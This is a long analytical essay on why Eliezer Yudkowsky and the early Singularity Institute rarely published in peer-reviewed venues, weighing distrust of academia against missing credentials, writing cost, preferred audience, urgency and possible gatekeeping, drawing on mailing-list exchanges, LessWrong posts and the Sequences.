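# Rationalist distrust of academia and the early AI risk researchers' absence from peer review

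## What the claim says and how it could be tested

In peer review, a journal or conference has outside specialists judge a paper before accepting it. This is the usual route to publication in most academic fields. The people who worked most on the dangers of advanced AI in the 2000s largely went without it, writing instead on mailing lists, blogs and their own websites. Luke Muehlhauser's *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011) pointed out that by March 2011 their main organisation, the Singularity Institute (SIAI), had existed for ten years without one publication in an established peer-reviewed journal. The institute's people did have some conference papers and a few chapters in academic books. Muehlhauser admired the institute and became its director later that year.

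One explanation is that these researchers stayed out of academic science because they had come to see it as slow, driven by status and poor at weighing evidence. A reader made this claim in a comment on David Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), an essay that urges AI safety researchers to write for academic venues: "Eliezer's grudge against academia has set back AI alignment". Eliezer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, and alignment is the current name for the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The comment offers no evidence for this explanation. Yudkowsky did criticise academia, but people who criticise an institution often have other reasons for staying out of it, and some take up the criticism only afterwards.

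### From submission to print

An author sends a manuscript to one journal at a time, since most journals will not consider a paper that another journal already has. An editor first checks whether the paper suits the journal. The USC Graduate Writing Coach calls this the "desk read" and says that some editors read closely while others skim. If the paper doesn't suit the journal, the editor rejects it without seeking outside opinions, which is called a desk rejection.

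A paper that survives goes to referees, the specialists who judge it. *How to peer review*, a guide from the publisher Springer Nature, puts their number at two or more. They usually work unpaid, and at many journals they do not know whose paper they are reading. Each writes a report, and the editor then rejects the paper, accepts it, or asks the authors to revise and resubmit. For minor revisions, according to *How Academic Peer Reviews are Conducted (Generally Speaking)*, the editor promises acceptance in return for a few changes. For the most extensive ones, the authors overhaul the whole paper and go through review again, sometimes with new referees. AI researchers send much of their work to conferences, which run a similar review to a deadline. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the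 fastest conferences take about three months.

An author who publishes gets criticism from people with no particular reason to be kind. Muehlhauser gave this as one of his reasons for publishing, because he expected some of the objections to be right and the institute's views to improve. A commenter on Krueger's essay was harsher, warning that researchers can easily think they are making progress when referees would quickly dismiss their work as a repeat of something the researchers had never read.

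A published paper also enters the record that others cite. Baker, who has edited engineering and science journals, defends quality control on the grounds that knowledge is cumulative and later authors base their arguments on published work. He grants that flawed papers get through all the time and that the process is bad at catching fraud.

Academics have far more to read than they have time for, and Muehlhauser thought it reasonable for them to use peer review as a filter. His example was Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a researcher interested in machine ethics, who might never have heard of Yudkowsky, or might not risk spending hours on work that no journal had accepted.

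An author who skips peer review can get some of its benefits elsewhere. Forum comments supply criticism, often within a day. A preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, gives other people something to cite. Peer review's role as a filter is the hardest to replace, because it affects readers who are not already paying attention.

### The people and their institutions

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an AI researcher and writer with no university degree. In the late 1990s he posted to Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people couldn't think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they knew. So he started a separate list, SL4, for the fourth and most shocking level. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the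 list's first email to 6 February 2000 and the founding of the Singularity Institute to 27 July 2000. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Brian and Sabine Atkins as the other founders.

The institute's subject was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's early name for both advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity and the study of how to build it. In January 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the announcement, MIRI (2013) explained that it had handed its annual conference and rationality teaching to other organisations and would now do only research.

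In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences there, a set of essays on reasoning, science and AI that includes his best-known complaints about how scientists work. In February 2009 those posts became the starting material for LessWrong, the discussion site where the "rationalist" community grew. Its members try to reason better, and many of them worry about AI. Deku-shrub, in *History of Less Wrong*, traces the essays to Yudkowsky's frustration with the SL4 mailing list, where he found people unable to reason in ways that seemed obvious to him. He then made less progress alone than he had hoped, so he decided to teach the skills first and find fellow researchers that way. This motive comes from a shortage of colleagues and doesn't depend on any view of universities.

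The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the obvious comparison group, since its researchers studied many of the same dangers from university posts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led it at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. It overlapped with the rationalist circle, and in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) counts the start of Overcoming Bias among FHI's early outreach. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, writes that FHI tried to shield its staff from ordinary academic pressures but only partly succeeded. In the early years its members "felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible".

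### Distrust as a cause

The claim is that the researchers stayed out of peer-reviewed venues by choice, because they distrusted academia, and that no one turned them away. This is true only if they had a low opinion of academic science when they were deciding where to publish, and would have submitted papers if their opinion had been better. The Sequences can show whether they had a low opinion, but not whether a better one would have led them to submit.

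A little bookkeeping makes the alternatives easier to compare. Roughly, an author has reason to submit a paper when

pB − C > A

where p is the chance of acceptance, B is what acceptance would bring, C is the cost of writing the paper in the required form and seeing it through, and A is the net value of putting the same ideas out some other way, say as a blog post. Distrust lowers B, because an author who thinks referees are poor judges won't prize their approval. Missing credentials lower p or raise C. A lack of time or skill raises C, and a liking for forums raises A. Refusal is a low p that the author discovers by trying. Any one of these can tip the balance. So can two or three together, none of which would have been enough alone, and in that case there may be no "main cause" to find.

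If distrust of academia kept the early AI risk researchers out of peer review, their criticism of academia should predate their absence. Yudkowsky posted a text called "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, according to the *Timeline*, and the Sequences began about seven years later. The views in the Sequences can explain his early habit of publishing outside journals only if he already held them in 2000, in which case the old list archives should contain them. Otherwise, something else started the habit and distrust at most kept it going.

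If distrust kept these researchers out of peer review, a researcher with a doctorate, a post and the same low opinion of journals should also have stayed away, and someone in the circle who thought well of universities should have been more willing to submit. Opinions did differ. In a 2017 conversation reprinted as *Intellectual progress inside and outside academia*, the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Slepnev called his dealings with academia quite pleasant. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky thought the obvious strategy for getting real work done was to "not subject yourself to any academic incentives or bureaucratic processes", and he included most peer review in that. His remark directly links distrust to staying out, but he made it seventeen years after founding the institute. People tend to give neater reasons for their past decisions than they had at the time, so the remark is much weaker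 evidence of why he acted as he did in 2000 or 2005 than of what he thought in 2017.

The commenter under Krueger's essay made a second charge: that Yudkowsky's influence had made staying out a norm even among people who never worked for him. This needs separate evidence, since a newcomer can pick up the habit without the opinion behind it. Transformer reports that when Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish, they tended to give three reasons, none of which was distrust: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. This is one professor's stylised account of a few conversations, though, and it dates from about two decades after the institute began.

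### Credentials, cost, audience and refusal

Yudkowsky had no degree, no supervisor and no department. Muehlhauser began his advice on getting published by saying that the easiest way is to be a respected academic with a long record at a major university, and the next best is to find a co-author who is one. A commenter objected that most journals hide the author's name from referees, so affiliation shouldn't matter. If so, credentials matter less because of snobbery than because of what comes with them: training in the genre, a library login, colleagues who read drafts, and a career that rewards papers. If this explanation is correct, like-minded people with university posts should publish, and outsiders should start to publish once they find academic co-authors, even if they think no better of academia than before. Career incentives somewhat complicate the comparison between the two groups.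 According to Sandberg, FHI's staff wrote papers partly because they had to, so we can't tell from their output alone how much was due to being able to publish and how much to being obliged to.

Papers also take time and a particular skill. Muehlhauser described reading hundreds of articles to learn a field's vocabulary and then placing each argument among the existing ones, work he called "a godawful slog". Yudkowsky replied that nobody at the institute could do it except himself and Carl Shulman, a colleague, and that he was busy writing a book. A university post does not remove this work. Stuart Armstrong, an FHI researcher, said in the 2017 conversation that he could surely have published some of his older arguments if he had been willing to adapt them to the format. If the time and skill required were the decisive obstacle, the institute should publish in easier formats such as technical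 reports first, and in journals once it has money and hires people who know how to write for them.

Effort and distrust are the hardest two explanations to separate, because whether a paper seems worth the effort depends on what the researcher expects to gain from it. One commenter under Krueger's essay accepted that researchers thought papers were not worth the effort, but said they might have judged the effort correctly or might be exaggerating it because academic writing is boring and frustrating. Distrust could also lead them to undervalue what they would gain. A useful test is what happens when somebody else offers to do the work, since an author put off only by the labour should accept. Muehlhauser came close to making that offer in 2011, when he said he would love to write a new version of one of Yudkowsky's papers with him, in the mainstream style, for an AI journal.

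Some writers have other readers in mind. "Philosophers are not the actual audience," Yudkowsky wrote under Muehlhauser's post. He wanted to reach the general public and competent researchers on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Forums are also quick. A neuroscientist who had moved to publishing on LessWrong argued under Krueger's essay that comments do the job of peer review without the wait. If this preference was the main cause, these writers should have taken care over their public writing and stuck with forums even when an editor would have welcomed a paper. They should also praise forums more than they criticize journals. In practice, the praise and the criticism are mixed. In the 2017 conversation, Yudkowsky said that real progress needs four layers of conversation and that journals allow only three, which is both a reason to like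 mailing lists and a complaint about journals.

If gatekeeping kept the early AI risk researchers out of peer review, their absence was not their choice. Gatekeeping here means the refusal of work by editors, referees or institutions, whether for good reasons or bad. It should leave evidence such as submissions, rejection letters and referees' reports. Academic hostility is plausible, since Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off the whole field as "very fringe". Still, that low opinion doesn't show that papers were rejected. Rejections stay private unless somebody mentions them, and desk rejections come without reports, so the surviving evidence probably understates how many there were. But these researchers habitually argued in public, and if journals had turned them down repeatedly, some of them would likely have written about it.

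Authors who expect a rejection may never submit, and then there are no rejection letters to find. The remaining evidence would be weaker, such as an abandoned draft, an enquiry to an editor, or a remark that no journal would take the paper. Such remarks are also ambiguous, because someone who says that referees wouldn't understand a paper may be right about the referees or may just distrust them. The way to find out is to look at what happened when somebody with similar ideas did submit.

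## Working without a degree or a university, 2000 to 2010

Yudkowsky didn't attend high school or college and taught himself instead. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writings. Yudkowsky was twenty when he co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. His co-founders, the Atkinses, paid for his research, so he didn't need a university post to live on.

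### Websites and book chapters

Yudkowsky's two best-known early texts went straight onto the institute's website. Cato Unbound's short author biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, dates *Creating Friendly AI: The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures* to 2001. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed, roughly, that a Friendly AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The idea of rewriting it for a journal came up only later.

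No referee read either text before it appeared. Some of the resulting problems are visible in Raw_Power's *Discussion*, a LessWrong thread about what Yudkowsky had achieved in his own field. One commenter thought the 2001 text his most brilliant work but complained that he had since changed his perspective, "and no one knows why". A journal would probably have made him explain how the new position differed from the old one. Another commenter had looked at the plans for Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky designed and never finished. The plans described a supposedly new way of managing memory, which the commenter thought sounded just like one that programmers had used for decades. That is one person's opinion of an abandoned project, but a specialist referee would quickly catch that kind of mistake.

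Yudkowsky did write for academic books. In November 2002 he described "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" as a chapter for a collection edited by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. In 2008 he had two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, one on the biases that distort people's judgement of global risks and one on AI. Editors usually invite such chapters, so the risk of refusal is much lower than for a journal submission, and p in the inequality pB − C > A is close to 1. Yudkowsky spent months on the first of these chapters, which he would hardly have done if he had thought academic publication worthless. He seems to have been willing to write academic work when somebody wanted it.

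### The quarrel of November 2002

In November 2002 the Atkinses announced they could no longer support the institute, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, began looking for other funding. Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, advised him to get a degree, though he knew Yudkowsky had rejected this advice before. Finney thought a degree would make funding easier to get because, sadly, credentials often counted for more than good ideas.

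In *The nature of academia*, Yudkowsky (2002) refused again the same day and gave his reasons at length. He argued that science can accept a correct theory against any opposition once experiments support it, but that reputation wins before then. His example was Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed building things molecule by molecule and worked out the physics in a technical book, *Nanosystems*. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, dismissed the idea, in Yudkowsky's view without doing any mathematics, and Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler's doctorate had not helped "one bit". He thought AI was worse than chemistry because its leading figures had got there by winning arguments rather than running experiments. He put his chance of persuading academic AI researchers of his theory at "effectively zero".

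More than four years before he wrote most of the Sequences, he already held the low opinion of academic science that people associate with them. He made exceptions, though, and thought that evolutionary psychologists and neuroscientists might listen to him because they still worked in a culture driven by experiment.

But in the same message he also argued that a doctorate would take four or eight years, and that the institute could always recruit somebody who had one. Finney had mentioned Yudkowsky's goal of reaching the Singularity, the point at which AI smarter than people takes over technological progress, by 2008. Yudkowsky asked whether he could "have those six years back" if enormous computing power suddenly seemed likely by 2010 and the world needed a complete theory of Friendly AI at once.

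The argument from urgency is easy to overlook, but it may be the most important one. Someone who thinks the decisive technology could be less than ten years away won't start an eight-year degree, even at a university they admire, and will resent spending months on a paper. Urgency raises A, the value of doing something else, even if every referee is wise and fair.

Anders Sandberg, who later worked at FHI, took academia's side. He worried that Yudkowsky would spend decades alone on a project, publish papers that nobody read because they didn't connect to anyone else's work, and then read in the newspaper that a funded research field had had the same idea. Yudkowsky replied the next day that he didn't mind being left out of history. He feared failing to build an AI, or somebody else building an unfriendly one first. He said that Sandberg was "thinking like an academic" and that the aim was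 to find enough people to build the AI, which didn't require convincing the field.

He had been considering a journal paper, "Toward an Evolutionary Psychology of General Intelligence", for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He expected it to interest a few people, gain him a little prestige and give something back to science. He would write it if that was worth more than whatever else he could do with a couple of months. This reasoning, which he worked out at the time, is more or less the inequality pB − C > A. It includes his distrust, since he didn't expect the paper to succeed without a working AI as evidence, along with the effort of writing and the value he put on his other work. The institute still had no publication in an established journal in 2011, so the paper evidently never came out in one.

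Sandberg then traced their disagreement to how hard it would be to make a "seed AI", a program that improves itself from a modest start. If Yudkowsky was right, a small skilled group would be enough. But if the problem was messy and needed many groups, as Sandberg thought, then even a slightly interesting paper could draw on the huge brainpower of the scientific community. He added that nobody needs a university post to take part in the debate. If this explanation is correct, two people could hold the same views about referees and still disagree about whether to publish, because they disagreed about how hard a seed AI would be to make.

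The 2002 messages rule out the possibility that Yudkowsky came up with his complaints in the Sequences to excuse a habit he already had, though they don't go back to the start of that habit. Finney's remark shows that Yudkowsky had refused to get a degree before November 2002, but not why.

### "Is That Your True Rejection?"

Six years later, in December 2008, Yudkowsky turned his answer to Finney into an essay, *Is That Your True Rejection?* It discusses people who hear about superintelligence and Friendly AI and say they needn't believe him because he doesn't have a PhD. Yudkowsky claims that they actually reject the idea at once because it resembles science fiction or an end-of-the-world cult. In his view, they look for a reason only when someone asks for one, and the missing PhD is the first respectable reason they find. He uses "true rejection" to mean whatever actually caused the person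 to say no.

As evidence, he notes that he also had no PhD when he wrote about human rationality, and people didn't raise the objection there. He predicts that if he got the degree, the same listeners would tell him to come back when he had tenure at a major university. He guesses that credentials start to override a stranger's first impression at about the level of a Nobel Prize.

Drexler spent six years writing up the technical details and earned a doctorate under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, but Yudkowsky had never heard that the people who had demanded a PhD changed their minds. When critics said that Yudkowsky lacked credentials, the institute made Professor Ben Goertzel its director of research, and nothing changed. It also took up OpenCog, an AI software project, after critics said that it wrote no code, but that made no difference either. Association with famous people,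 such as the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did seem to help.

The essay makes a good argument against getting a PhD to win over strangers, but its examples are weaker than they look. In 2002 Yudkowsky had allowed that one or two of the people who asked Drexler for a degree might have meant it and changed their minds once he had one, but the essay leaves them out. A commenter suggested that chemists ignored *Nanosystems* because it didn't explain how to synthesise the structures it described. If so, they objected to the content, and Drexler's doctorate didn't resolve that. Goertzel's appointment as research director is also a poor test, because his doctorate is little evidence for arguments that someone else wrote.

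Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's fellow blogger, replied in the comments that there need not be a single true objection. Many factors can go into an estimate, and it can be relevant whether the speaker has a PhD, whether people with PhDs have reviewed the claims, and what they said. This is easiest to see with Bayesian updating, which means changing the probability of a hypothesis by the rule of probability theory when evidence arrives. In its simplest form:

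new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener puts the odds of a strange claim being true at 1 to 1,000, and that people who make true claims of this sort are three times as likely to have a doctorate as people who make false ones. Learning that the claimant has a doctorate raises the odds to 3 to 1,000, and the listener still rejects the claim. If two independent experts then review it favourably, and each review multiplies the odds by 20, the odds become 1,200 to 1,000, a little better than even. Yudkowsky can therefore be right that the degree alone would change nobody's answer, even if Hanson is right that credentials and reviews are evidence. A listener who asks for a PhD and then for something else may be unfairly raising the standard, or may need more than one piece of evidence.

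Hanson's stronger objection was that very few things convince average people of anything unusual, so Yudkowsky should care much more about experts who could build on his work and endorse it. The essay is mostly about strangers who don't know the subject. Experts can read the argument itself, and if they reject it for a journal, they usually have to explain why in writing. Their report may be unfair or obtuse, but it's one of the few ways an author can get something like a true rejection from a reader.

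Some commenters thought persuasion was the wrong reason to want a PhD. One said that science students learn to build careful models and then watch them fail nine times out of ten when tested, which would teach caution to anyone with grand ideas. A doctoral student in computer vision disagreed, saying he spent most of his days writing software for a group of sociologists.

### A doctorate on his own terms

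In the same comments, Yudkowsky said he was willing to earn a PhD under what he called the old rules, by making an original contribution to knowledge and showing that he had mastered a field. He objected to a credential that showed the holder had "spent X number of years in a building". He had a theory ready to write up if a professor would let him simply write and defend a thesis in analytic philosophy. He might need a bachelor's degree first, and he hoped to find a university that would let him earn it entirely by examination. He ruled out a master's unless he could earn it the same way.

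The theory concerned puzzles like Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, you should take both boxes because your choice can't change what is already in them. People who do this nearly always end up with $1,000. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* treats the decision-maker as a computation correlated with other computations, including the predictor's. Under his theory, you should take only the closed box. You should also cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

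He made the offer again in a 2009 LessWrong post about problems the theory couldn't yet solve. He wrote that a full account would take a long series of posts and wasn't his highest writing priority unless someone let him do a PhD thesis on it. Elsewhere he called this his "standing offer" and complained that universities demanded eight years of class attendance.

Readers told him that it didn't have to take eight years. British and Australasian universities award doctorates on the thesis alone, and one commenter named a philosopher in Australia he could write to. Another warned that these universities were unlikely to admit anyone without a first degree or some very impressive substitute. One reply was "Nobody's going to offer. You have to ask them." Nothing in these exchanges suggests that he did ask. He faced a real barrier to entering a doctoral programme, but he didn't find out how hard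 it would be to overcome, and he had decided in advance to spend little time trying.

Journals, however, don't require a degree, and as Sandberg had pointed out in 2002, nobody needs a university post to join the debate. While the offer stood, other people were waiting for the theory. *Towards a New Decision Theory* set out to build an alternative because there seemed "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish soon. Yudkowsky responded with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which he presented as a list of starting ideas from which readers with enough background could reconstruct the theory.

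When a critic called the theory vaporware, Yudkowsky applied the argument about PhDs to journals. He said people first told him to show that he could invent something new, and then to get it published. If he did that, the same people would say, "Anyone can publish a paper, where are the prominent scholars who support you?" This is direct evidence that distrust lowered the value he expected from a journal paper.

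Wei Dai, one of the readers who had understood the theory best, answered this with a reason unrelated to prestige, and I think he was right. He said that he could follow the theory intuitively and get research ideas from it, but he couldn't look for flaws in it. A scientific description should be detailed enough for a reader to find any flaws. Yudkowsky then explained that he had one central part as an equation, but it contained a black box he hadn't finished formalising, and he didn't know how to formalise the treatment of logical uncertainty. He said he could have dressed it up in Greek letters, and he thought earlier decision theorists had fooled themselves by doing that.

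His candour is to his credit, but it is hard to reconcile with the offer of December 2008, when he described the theory as general, mathematically elegant and ready to be written. By his own later account, a paper in 2009 would have described an unfinished theory. Even a researcher who loved journals might have held it back. The institute eventually published the theory itself in a report, *Timeless Decision Theory*, which a bibliography entry dates to 2010. One LessWrong reader looked for the promised formal statement of the algorithm, couldn't find it, and then discovered that the manuscript broke off before the end. Years later a successor theory was submitted to a philosophy journal, as one of the referees recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

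### Complaints from LessWrong in 2010

By 2010 some of the institute's own sympathisers were unhappy about its standing with academics. A graduate student in pure mathematics, who commented on GiveWell's blog as Jonah S. (2010), wrote *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010). He wanted to interest many clever people he had met at graduate school in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find his claims credible, and Jonah S. thought this made them less inclined to consider the subject. He urged donors to withhold their money until the institute's staff were more careful about making claims that people wouldn't believe.

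A follow-up on 19 August, *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, was more personal and questioned Yudkowsky's view of his own importance. In the surrounding discussions, one contributor said academics had hardly produced a careful rebuttal of the institute's ideas, but that the institute hadn't done enough to ask for their criticism. These complaints concern credibility in general more than journals, and they come largely from the critics' own acquaintances. Jonah S. soon regretted how he had communicated, and said so in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. In a note added to the first post in 2014, he said it had rested on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, but that he still considered the concerns legitimate.

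Jonah S. had also corresponded with Michael Vassar, then the institute's president. He understood Vassar to think that people put off by remarks like Yudkowsky's were too irrational to be much use on the problem anyway, though he said he might have misunderstood. If he understood correctly, Vassar's view took the reasoning of "Is That Your True Rejection?" a step further by treating the people who walked away as no loss. An organisation that believes this has little reason to court academics and is unlikely to find out if it has misjudged them.

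Others defended the institute. A donor and former visiting fellow said that nobody there would deny it had public relations problems, and that the staff had been busy with their annual conference and an academic workshop that followed it. Another defender pointed to the institute's links with FHI and a list of papers by its researchers, and said it was simply false that they weren't trying. A sceptic objected that most academics would call these papers research reports until a reputable journal accepted them, and suggested that FHI might start a journal for this kind of work.

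A commenter replied that suitable journals already existed, including *Minds and Machines*, *Ethics and Information Technology* and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, and that an AI journal had accepted a paper by Hanson on economic growth with machine intelligence. The commenter added that the institute's people were working to submit their current papers. So the institute's supporters knew where such work could be submitted, and they didn't say that any of those journals had rejected it.

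One participant in the discussion remembered Yudkowsky saying, roughly, that academia hadn't rejected his ideas and that he just hadn't done the work of getting its attention. When the participant asked why not, another guessed that Yudkowsky had limited time and more important things to do, and added that most academic work was little better than trial and error. The recollection is second-hand and the explanation is someone else's guess, but both agree with what Yudkowsky had written in 2002. Some of his colleagues were less reluctant to seek academic attention. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute reported that Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to publish the group's ideas in academia, partly for the prestige.

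## The Sequences on the limits of science, 2007 to 2008

In his 2002 messages, Yudkowsky complained that scientists went by reputation until an experiment forced them to change their minds. By May 2008 he was also criticising the rules that honest scientists try to follow, in a run of posts at the end of a long series on quantum physics. A later book groups these posts as *Science and Rationality*.

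Yudkowsky capitalizes "Science" when he means the ideal, in which somebody proposes a theory, derives a new prediction from it, and accepts whatever the experiment shows. He thinks everyone already knows how academia, the actual people and institutions, falls short of this ideal, and he mostly criticizes the ideal itself. Journals and referees belong to academia, so a reader can accept nearly everything he says about Science and still have no view on whether to submit a paper.

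He explains this choice of target in *Science Isn't Strict Enough*. At eighteen he had a theory that consciousness came from exotic physics inside neurons. It made a prediction and he was willing to see it tested, which he thought was all a good scientist had to do. Five years later he decided the theory had been stupid. It bothered him that he could have spent ten years testing it and still have counted as a good scientist, as long as he admitted at the end that he was wrong. He adds that he wasn't "shot down by a journal editor with a grudge". The remark is slight evidence against gatekeeping as an explanation, though it concerns this one theory and not his work on AI.

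The story is an odd reason to avoid referees. Yudkowsky wanted somebody to tell him he had picked the wrong hypothesis before he wasted ten years on it. Grant panels and referees do this regularly, though not always well.

### Thirty years or thirty days

Yudkowsky makes his complaint about speed in a short story, *The Failures of Eld Science*. In a future where scientists train in secret societies, a teacher called Jeffreyssai asks his students why the old physicists took more than thirty years to understand quantum mechanics. One student mentions grant proposals, unwilling undergraduates and the thirty papers a year needed for tenure. Another replies that senior physicists could escape all that, since Schrödinger supposedly found his equation during a month in a villa with his mistress. Jeffreyssai answers that the old scientists thought thirty years was acceptable. They relied on getting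 to the truth eventually, after a new generation had grown up with the better theory.

He then asks whether a major problem could take one month, and does a sum:

30 days × 16 waking hours × 60 minutes = 28,800 minutes

28,800 minutes ÷ 5 minutes per original thought = 5,760 thoughts

A student asks whether anyone can work at that rate. The teacher says no, but adds that it's equally unrealistic to suppose that one problem needs 5,760 insights.

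The sum shows that a lack of thinking time can't explain a delay of decades. But this holds only if the existing evidence is already enough to settle the answer in principle, a condition the teacher states first. Scientists often have to wait for a telescope or a clinical trial, however fast they think. The sum also leaves no time for finding out which thoughts are wrong. If one thought in a hundred is right, a month yields about 58 good ones, which the thinker still has to pick out from about 5,700 bad ones. Some thoughts also depend on earlier ones. Yudkowsky allows for this at the end of the story, when the teacher gives five students 480 waking minutes for their homework and calculates that they can have 480 insights between them but only 96 in series.

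Slow peer review doesn't delay the author's thinking either. A referee who takes six months delays the journal's approval, but in fields that accept preprints, others can read the paper in the meantime. The story's complaint applies better to funding, because a researcher who needs the money can't start until the agency decides. Jeffreyssai's own example of institutional delay is a grant agency that takes six months to decide on a proposal.

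Yudkowsky's sum originally gave 19,200 waking minutes instead of 28,800. A reader pointed out the error in the comments, and the story now has the right figure. When anyone can check an error with a calculator, commenters catch it as well as a referee would, and much faster.

### Science against Bayes

The old physicists supposedly failed to work out how to interpret quantum mechanics. The theory describes a particle by a wavefunction, which can combine several possible outcomes. An electron, for example, can be in a combination of "spin up" and "spin down", but anyone who measures it sees only one of the two. In the usual textbook version of the Copenhagen interpretation, measurement collapses the wavefunction, so that one outcome remains and the other disappears.

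According to the many-worlds interpretation, there is no collapse. The equation that governs the electron also governs the measuring device and the physicist, so the mixture spreads to them too. One version of the physicist sees "up", another sees "down", and the two soon lose any practical means of affecting each other, a process physicists call decoherence. The two interpretations predict the same results for every experiment anyone can do today.

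Yudkowsky thinks many-worlds is clearly right, and in *The Dilemma* he uses it to contrast the rules of Science with Bayesian reasoning. He chose physics because "simple" can have a strict meaning there. You could write each theory as a computer program and count the lines. The vast number of worlds in many-worlds doesn't lengthen its program, and Yudkowsky argues that collapse would lengthen it by adding a rule.

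A Bayesian needs a prior, the probability of a theory before the evidence comes in. One way to set it is to halve the probability for every extra bit, or binary digit, that the theory takes to write down:

prior probability ∝ 2^(−length in bits)

Solomonoff induction, which Yudkowsky treats as the ideal, is a formal method built on this idea. Suppose that theories A and B predict the same results and that B needs 10 more bits. Before any experiment, the odds in favour of A are

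2^10 = 1,024 to 1

Bayesian updating multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two theories give to the result. Both theories give every result the same probability, so the ratio is always 1, and the odds are still 1,024 to 1 after a million experiments. A Bayesian with this prior is about 99.9% sure of A, while a scientist who judges only by experiments has no reason to prefer either theory. Yudkowsky complains that in practice physicists kept the collapse theory because somebody happened to propose it first.

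Ten bits is an invented figure, and the real number would depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for "measurement", theory B might come out five bits shorter than A, making the odds 32 to 1 in B's favour. Usually this matters little, because enough evidence overwhelms any reasonable difference in priors. But Yudkowsky wanted an example where only the prior could decide between the theories. If two theories always make the same predictions, evidence can never correct a prior skewed by a bad choice of language.

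The length of the many-worlds program is in dispute. If every outcome happens, defenders of many-worlds have to explain why physicists should expect some outcomes more often than others, and any extra assumption they need for this makes the program longer. Many experts share Yudkowsky's view. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who compares the resistance to many-worlds to Galileo refusing to believe that the Earth orbits the Sun. Yudkowsky warned readers at the start of his physics series that a sizable community of scientists disagreed with him. The case therefore shows that a Bayesian can reach a conclusion where the experimental rule gives none, but not that Yudkowsky's conclusion is correct.

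Several readers denied that anyone has to choose between Science and Bayes. Peter Turney, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of science, commented that Yudkowsky's "Science" was essentially Karl Popper's view that a theory is scientific if an experiment could prove it false. He added that later philosophers had extensively criticised and revised this view. In a later discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] The Dilemma*, one reader called the scientific method a special case of Bayesian reasoning. Another replied that the conflict arises only when two theories make the same predictions. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a related complaint in *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation* (2015). He points out that there is a Bayesian approach in which researchers can and should check their models, using probabilities while still letting the data show that they were wrong.

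In *Changing the Definition of Science*, Yudkowsky admits that he is less of a lonely iconoclast than he seems. He quotes a magazine article on Colin Howson, a leading advocate of replacing Popper's account of science with degrees of belief. Howson, a university philosopher, held views like Yudkowsky's about Bayes and argued for them in academic books. Deutsch, whose views on many-worlds are like Yudkowsky's, has published on quantum theory in physics journals. Those views therefore can't by themselves explain why Yudkowsky did without academic publishing.

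Yudkowsky lists three differences between himself and academic Bayesians. He can say extreme things more freely because he isn't in academia, he doubts that teaching probability theory alone would be enough, and he thinks people can do better than present-day science. He mentions the first as a benefit of already being outside academia, but doesn't say it was why he chose to be outside.

### Who checks the prior

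Yudkowsky himself gives these essays' best defence of the experimental rule in *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, where he compares Science to libertarianism, taking up a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Libertarians, he says, want few regulations because they distrust fine-sounding plans and the people who would carry them out. The founders of modern science likewise refused to replace Aristotle's armchair reasoning with their own. They assumed that every scientist would cling stubbornly to a pet theory, and they put that stubbornness to use. A scientist can win only by making a prediction that might fail, and other people must be able to repeat the result.

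Yudkowsky grants that this works less well when scientists play academic politics, manipulate their statistics or don't bother to replicate each other's work. He still thinks the system is somewhat more trustworthy than the people in it.

Yudkowsky also sees the danger of dropping the rule. If physicists may adopt many-worlds because it seems more elegant, he writes in *The Dilemma*, other people may put angels into every theory for the same reason. His example is Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved an important theorem about Bayesian reasoners. Aumann is also an Orthodox Jew who helped to test whether the Torah contained hidden prophecies, and concluded that the project had not confirmed them. Yudkowsky asks whether Aumann would be better off believing that mathematics had freed him from experiments.

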